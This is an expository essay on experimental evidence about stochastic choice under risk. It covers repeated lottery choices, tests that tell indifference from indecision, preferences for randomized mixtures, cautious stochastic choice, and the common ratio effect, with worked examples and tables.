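Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries that paid up to about ten dollars. In three questions, one lottery dominated the other, meaning that it gave at least as good a chance of reaching every amount. In three more, one lottery was clearly better without dominating, and the other four questions were hard. Subjects first answered each question three times, with the repetitions far apart and unannounced. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing that they would be repeated. Only one randomly selected round counted for payment, so nobody could spread their risks by varying their answers.

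When the repetitions were far apart, 90 percent of subjects changed their answer to at least one question, and 71 percent did when the repetitions came in a row. Almost all the changes were on the hard questions. Between 33 and 51 percent of subjects switched on each hard question, and at most 6 percent switched on any other question.

Agranov and Ortoleva doubt that indifference explains the switching, since exact indifference should be rare. A rough calculation supports them. Someone who is indifferent and tosses a fair coin each time gives three identical answers with probability 1/4, and so switches with probability 3/4. When the repetitions came in a row, the switching rates on the four hard questions were 48, 45, 33 and 38 percent, so the average subject switched on 1.64 of them. If indifference caused all of this switching, the average subject would have to be exactly indifferent in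 about 2.2 of the four questions.

Whether a regular measure can explain the switching depends on how often people draw a new utility function. Agranov and Ortoleva assume that a person keeps the same one while answering the same question several times in a row. On that assumption, random expected utility fits the 23 percent of subjects who switched only when the repetitions were far apart, but not the 61 percent who also switched when they were in a row. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a new draw for every answer would fit both groups, but it is odd to suppose that tastes change within seconds.

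Another part of the experiment does not depend on this assumption. Subjects saw each question once more with a third option, in which the computer tossed a fair coin to choose between the two lotteries and deducted five cents from the winnings. Twenty-nine percent of them chose the coin at least once. For an expected-utility maximizer who prefers more money to less, the coin toss without the fee is worth no more than the better lottery, so the fee makes it strictly worse, even if the person is indifferent between the two lotteries. About 24 percent chose the coin on a hard question, compared with 8 percent on an easy one and 4 percent where one lottery dominated, so mistakes probably explain only a small part of the result.

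Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the design with 109 students in Rome and different lotteries. With repetitions far apart, 34 percent of decisions on easy pairs and 38 percent on hard pairs departed from the subject's reference choice. With repetitions in a row, the figures were 20 and 27 percent. Subjects still switched, but easy and hard pairs no longer differed sharply. This may be partly because one "easy" pair offered a choice between a 37.5 percent chance of 10 and a 12.5 percent chance of 30. These have the same average, so anyone who cares only about average winnings would be indifferent.

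### Treating switches as indifference

In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) account for indifference more carefully. Their 308 subjects in St Andrews and Bonn saw 15 menus of two to four money lotteries five times each. Subjects could always postpone a decision by answering "I'm not choosing now", which cost half a pound or half a euro if the computer later selected that decision for payment. Dohmen and Gerasimou then combined each subject's five answers to a menu into one set, and tested whether a single ranking of the lotteries, possibly with ties, could explain each set as the best lotteries in its menu.

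A single ranking explained all 75 decisions for 80 subjects, about a quarter of the sample, and 46 of these rankings contained ties. Expected utility explained the choices of 53 subjects, but an analyst who did not allow for ties would have classified 21 of them as inconsistent.

One of the 21 was risk neutral and so indifferent among all lotteries with the same average. When two lotteries had the same average, the other 20 always chose the less spread-out one. These choices rank three of the lotteries strictly, so almost the only possible tie is between one of these and a fourth lottery, which pays 24 with 35 percent probability, 9 with 40 percent probability and otherwise nothing. But a person whose taste varies slightly around the point where those two lotteries are equally good would also switch between them and no others. Five answers per menu are not enough to distinguish this person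 from someone who is exactly indifferent.

The number of risk-neutral subjects is more useful for the population interpretation. Only one of the 53 subjects who fit expected utility was risk neutral, meaning that they cared only about average winnings. In the earlier group of 200 people, 60 were risk neutral, which made ties a serious problem.

Some of the variation was also temporary. The share of subjects whose choices fit a strict ranking rose from 34 percent in the first round of 15 menus to 57.5 percent in the fifth, although they received no feedback. If people drew their utility functions independently each time from a fixed measure, consistency should not improve. The early rounds therefore probably contain errors or hesitation that neither ties nor random tastes explain.

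Subjects' decisions to postpone also suggest hesitation. They postponed 192 times out of 1,540 on a pair of lotteries with awkward probabilities such as 62.5 percent, and 20 people postponed that choice all five times. An indifferent person has little reason to risk a fee by postponing, since either lottery would do. A random choice rule cannot describe this behaviour unless it treats postponing as an option.

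### Telling indifference from indecision

A person who cannot compare two options may switch between them just as an indifferent person does. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, propose a way to tell the two apart that uses only the list of options a person sometimes chooses from each menu. Indifference can explain the choices if there is a complete and transitive ranking under which those options are exactly the best ones in every menu. Indecision can explain them if there is a transitive ranking, possibly with some pairs left uncompared, under which those options are exactly the ones in each menu that no other option is strictly better than.

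A third option can help distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. Suppose someone chooses the book over the concert ticket half the time and the book over the wine half the time, but always chooses the ticket over the wine. If switching meant indifference, the book would be as good as the ticket and as good as the wine, so the ticket and the wine would be equally good. But this person always prefers the ticket, so indifference cannot explain the switching. The person may instead be unable to compare the book with either of the others.

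If two options are equally good, any third option compares the same way with both. An experimenter can therefore test for indifference by adding a small bonus to one of them. Someone indifferent between a book and a ticket will always choose the book plus a dollar over the ticket, while an undecided person may keep switching. A person with random tastes may also keep switching, so the bonus doesn't distinguish random tastes from indecision.

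Ok and Tserenjigmid stress that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient. Someone who takes the book over the ticket 99 percent of the time can pass the test for indifference, though occasional mistakes are a likelier explanation. Anyone who chooses every option in every menu with positive probability passes automatically.

With lotteries, people who are indifferent can also fail the test for indifference. Someone with a fair tie-breaker who is indifferent between x and y sometimes chooses the lottery z halfway between them from {x, z}, but never from {x, y, z}. This person fails the test because Ok and Tserenjigmid's definition requires an indifferent person to sometimes choose each of the best options. They also fail the test for indecision, because nothing in the menu is strictly better than z. The method therefore works for people who give every best option some chance, which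 Gul and Pesendorfer's tie-breakers do not do.

### Choosing a mixture

Under a regular measure, people never choose a mixture of other lotteries in the menu, but an expected-utility maximizer who is indifferent among those lotteries may choose the mixture. If people often choose mixtures, then either ties are common and people break them differently than Gul and Pesendorfer's procedure does, or people do not maximize expected utility.

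Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, let subjects choose from continuous ranges of mixtures and found that many preferred mixtures in ways that rule out expected utility. Subjects who mixed more also tended to switch more in repeated choices. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, reports that 94.4 percent of Feldman and Rehbeck's subjects showed some preference for mixing. Adeney also describes a follow-up by Rehbeck and Stelnicki in which people mixed two sure amounts of money, and more than 70 percent of the mixtures gave the smaller amount some probability. Nobody who prefers more money to less is indifferent between the two amounts, so some mixing must come from error or a liking for mixing itself.

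There are at least three explanations for why people choose a mixture. They may strictly prefer it to both of its components. They may prefer one component but choose with some noise, so that the weights reflect how often they would pick each. Or they may be unsure which component they prefer. Adeney tested these explanations on 900 online participants, divided equally among three versions of an experiment.

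In the main version, participants answered twelve questions, each showing two lotteries and a slider with eleven positions, from all weight on one lottery to all weight on the other. They could also skip a question and receive an undisclosed mixture. In the second part, they used the slider again, this time with one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had made from it.

The three explanations predict different answers in the second part. Someone who made the mixture because it was the best one available should put all the weight on it. If the first weights reflect noisy choice, a lottery that got more than half the weight should again get more than half against the mixture, and one that got less than half should again get less than half. Someone who skipped the first question for lack of a preference should also skip the second.

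In 49.5 percent of the slider answers, people chose a mixture of the two original lotteries. Each slider question is a menu of eleven lotteries, nine of them mixtures of the other two, so a regular measure gives the mixtures a total probability of zero. Exact indifference would permit these answers, but people would have to be indifferent in about half of the questions. The slider may also encourage answers in the middle, and the most common mixture was an even split.

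| Explanation | Main version | Told that the mixture would return | Ten separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for mixing | 14.8% | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Noisy choice | 75.7% | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| Neither | 20.2% | 18.4% | 19.0% |

The table shows the share of answers that fit each explanation, counting only cases where participants answered both parts and chose a mixture in the first. Some answers fit two explanations, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent. In the last version, participants made ten choices between the two lotteries instead of using the slider, and the share of choices for each lottery determined the mixture. Uncertainty about preferences explained the answers poorly in the main version, since participants who skipped a question still answered the related one in the second part 76 percent of the time.

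Adeney concludes that noisy choice is the main reason for mixing. The evidence for this is weaker than the 75.7 percent suggests, because noisy choice is consistent with a wide range of answers. If participants had kept their first weights but answered the second part at random, 68.5 percent would still have fitted that explanation. The case against a preference for mixing is also weaker than the first column suggests. Random answers would have fitted such a preference 18.2 percent of the time, and the observed share rose above that when participants knew their own mixtures would reappear.

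These results also do not support random expected utility in particular. Suppose a person's first mixture gives lottery ℓ a weight of 0.7 and ℓ′ a weight of 0.3. Mixing both original options with ℓ produces the choice between ℓ and this mixture, so by linearity the choice probabilities should be the same. As Adeney notes, the model therefore predicts a weight of 0.7 on ℓ in the second part too, whereas any weight above one half passes the test for noisy choice.

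### Mixing on purpose

*Deliberately Stochastic* gives the main formal account of a preference for mixing. In its model, a person considers the lotteries in a menu and every way of choosing among them at random, then adopts the option whose overall chances they like best. Someone who maximizes expected utility gains nothing from randomizing. In a special case called cautious stochastic choice, a person has several utility functions. For each function, the person finds the sure amount that is as good as the lottery, and values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts.

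Suppose a person has two utility functions. Under the first, each dollar below 20 counts double. Under the second, each dollar above 60 counts half. The lottery p gives a 90 percent chance of 60 dollars, and q gives 40 or 70 dollars with equal chances.

| Lottery | Sure amount, first function | Sure amount, second function | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | $52.00 | $54.00 | $52.00 |
| q | $55.00 | $52.50 | $52.50 |
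| Even mixture of p and q | $53.50 | $53.25 | $53.25 |

The mixture is better than either lottery because p has a low value under the first function and q has a low value under the second. The best mixture gives p a weight of 5/9 and is worth about 53.33 dollars, so this person chooses p from {p, q} with probability 5/9. Under random expected utility with the same two functions, the person would also sometimes choose p and sometimes q, but would never pay for a coin toss.

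This behaviour violates monotonicity as well as extremeness, because removing one option can make another less likely to be chosen. Let r be a lottery that gives the best mixture of p and q with probability 99 percent and otherwise pays nothing. Its value is 52.60 dollars. From {p, q, r} the person still chooses p with probability 5/9, because mixing p and q is better than choosing r. If we remove q, the person can no longer mix p with q and chooses r every time, so the probability of choosing p falls from 5/9 to zero.

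*Deliberately Stochastic* proves that if a person's underlying preferences are continuous and their randomness goes beyond breaking ties, their choices must violate monotonicity somewhere. Randomness counts as more than tie-breaking if the person still sometimes chooses each of two lotteries after either one becomes slightly worse. A test of monotonicity can therefore distinguish deliberate mixing from every kind of random utility.

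Dohmen and Gerasimou's data allow a direct but weak check of monotonicity. Only 83 of the 308 subjects (27 percent) had observed frequencies that satisfied the axiom in all their comparisons. But with five answers per menu, frequencies vary a lot by chance. Suppose someone chooses a lottery with probability one half from a pair and also from a larger menu, which is consistent with monotonicity. If they answer each menu five times, there is a 38 percent chance that they choose the lottery more often from the larger menu. So the data do not show that the choice probabilities of the other 73 percent violated the axiom.

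Subjects' explanations fit deliberate mixing better. In Agranov and Ortoleva's final questionnaire, 79 percent of those who had changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row said they did so on purpose, often mentioning hedging or diversification. But they gave these explanations after the fact. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that some people also randomize when one option is plainly better, which most models based on preferences, including this one, cannot explain.

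### The common ratio effect

The best-known evidence against linearity goes back to Maurice Allais's 1953 work. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 version, 80 percent of people chose a sure 3,000 over an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When they divided both chances by four, only 35 percent chose a 25 percent chance of 3,000 over a 20 percent chance of 4,000. This is called the common ratio effect because the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same.

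Linearity requires the two percentages to be equal, so no measure over expected-utility functions can produce these results, whether the measure is regular or has ties that a second utility function breaks. Indifference could explain the results if people broke ties differently in the two menus, but 45 percent of people would have to be exactly indifferent.

The older model, which adds an independent random error to each lottery's expected utility under a fixed utility function, can produce the effect without giving up expected utility altogether. Suppose everyone has the utility function (1, 0.6, 0) over 100 dollars, 40 dollars and nothing, and each error is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. A sure 40 dollars has expected utility 0.6 and a coin flip for 100 dollars has 0.5, and the errors reverse this ranking with probability 12.5 percent. Dividing both chances of winning by four lowers the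 expected utilities to 0.15 and 0.125. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size, but the errors stay as large as before, so they reverse the ranking more often.

| Model | Share choosing the 40 dollar option, original chances | Share choosing it, chances divided by four |
|---|---|---|
| Error added to each lottery | 87.5% | 62% |
| Utility function drawn at random, 87.5% of draws favouring the sure 40 dollars | 87.5% | 87.5% |

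In the second model, a draw fixes the utility of each prize, and all expected utilities then shrink together, so the better lottery remains better. In the first model, the random part belongs to the lottery and does not shrink. If people choose as in the first model, a drop from 87.5 to 62 percent is not evidence against a stable expected-utility preference. McGranaghan and colleagues therefore argued in 2024 that the usual comparison of percentages is biased. They instead asked people what amounts of money they considered as good as various gambles, and found no systematic common ratio effect.

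*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* disputes this conclusion. It first objects to the model with added errors. When errors are independent across lotteries, the values a person acts on fit an expected-utility function with probability zero, so the model already abandons the theory being tested. The model also lets people choose dominated lotteries. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, at most 6 percent of subjects switched on any question where one lottery dominated, and Dohmen and Gerasimou found that 7 percent of their subjects chose a dominated lottery in the first round and 3 percent in the last. Errors large enough to explain much of the common ratio effect should probably produce more of these choices.

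The second objection is that errors may enter people's valuations through a curved utility function. The average valuations can then be almost any pair of numbers, even for people who maximize expected utility apart from the errors, so comparing the two averages gives little evidence about linearity.

*Robust Testing* recommends a stricter test that works under both models. Added errors pull choice probabilities towards one half, but never past it if the errors are independent and identically distributed. A majority for the sure amount should therefore remain a majority after we divide the chances. In Kahneman and Tversky's problems, it did not. In an earlier survey of 143 experiments, the majority reversed in the direction of the common ratio effect in 41 percent of them and in the opposite direction in 7 percent. Chance could reverse a few narrow majorities, but it cannot explain such a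 large difference between the two directions.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own paired choices, which covered a wider range of amounts and probabilities, the stricter test found the effect in 10 percent of cases and its opposite in another 10 percent. This is not strong evidence for linearity, because even people who violate expected utility rarely reverse their choice when one lottery is much better. *Robust Testing* considered a hypothetical person who distorts probabilities according to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility. This person would reverse a choice in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of amounts and probabilities.

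Dohmen and Gerasimou tested linearity away from certainty. They took two lotteries with an average of 12 and halved the chances of winning in both. Thirty-two percent of subjects violated independence in the first round and twenty-five percent in the last. These individual violations would be compatible with linearity if equally many people switched in each direction.

The common ratio effect is a problem for random expected utility as a whole, but it doesn't show whether ties occur. Evidence about mixtures bears more directly on regularity, since indifference is one reason people might choose them. No experiment can test mixture continuity on its own.
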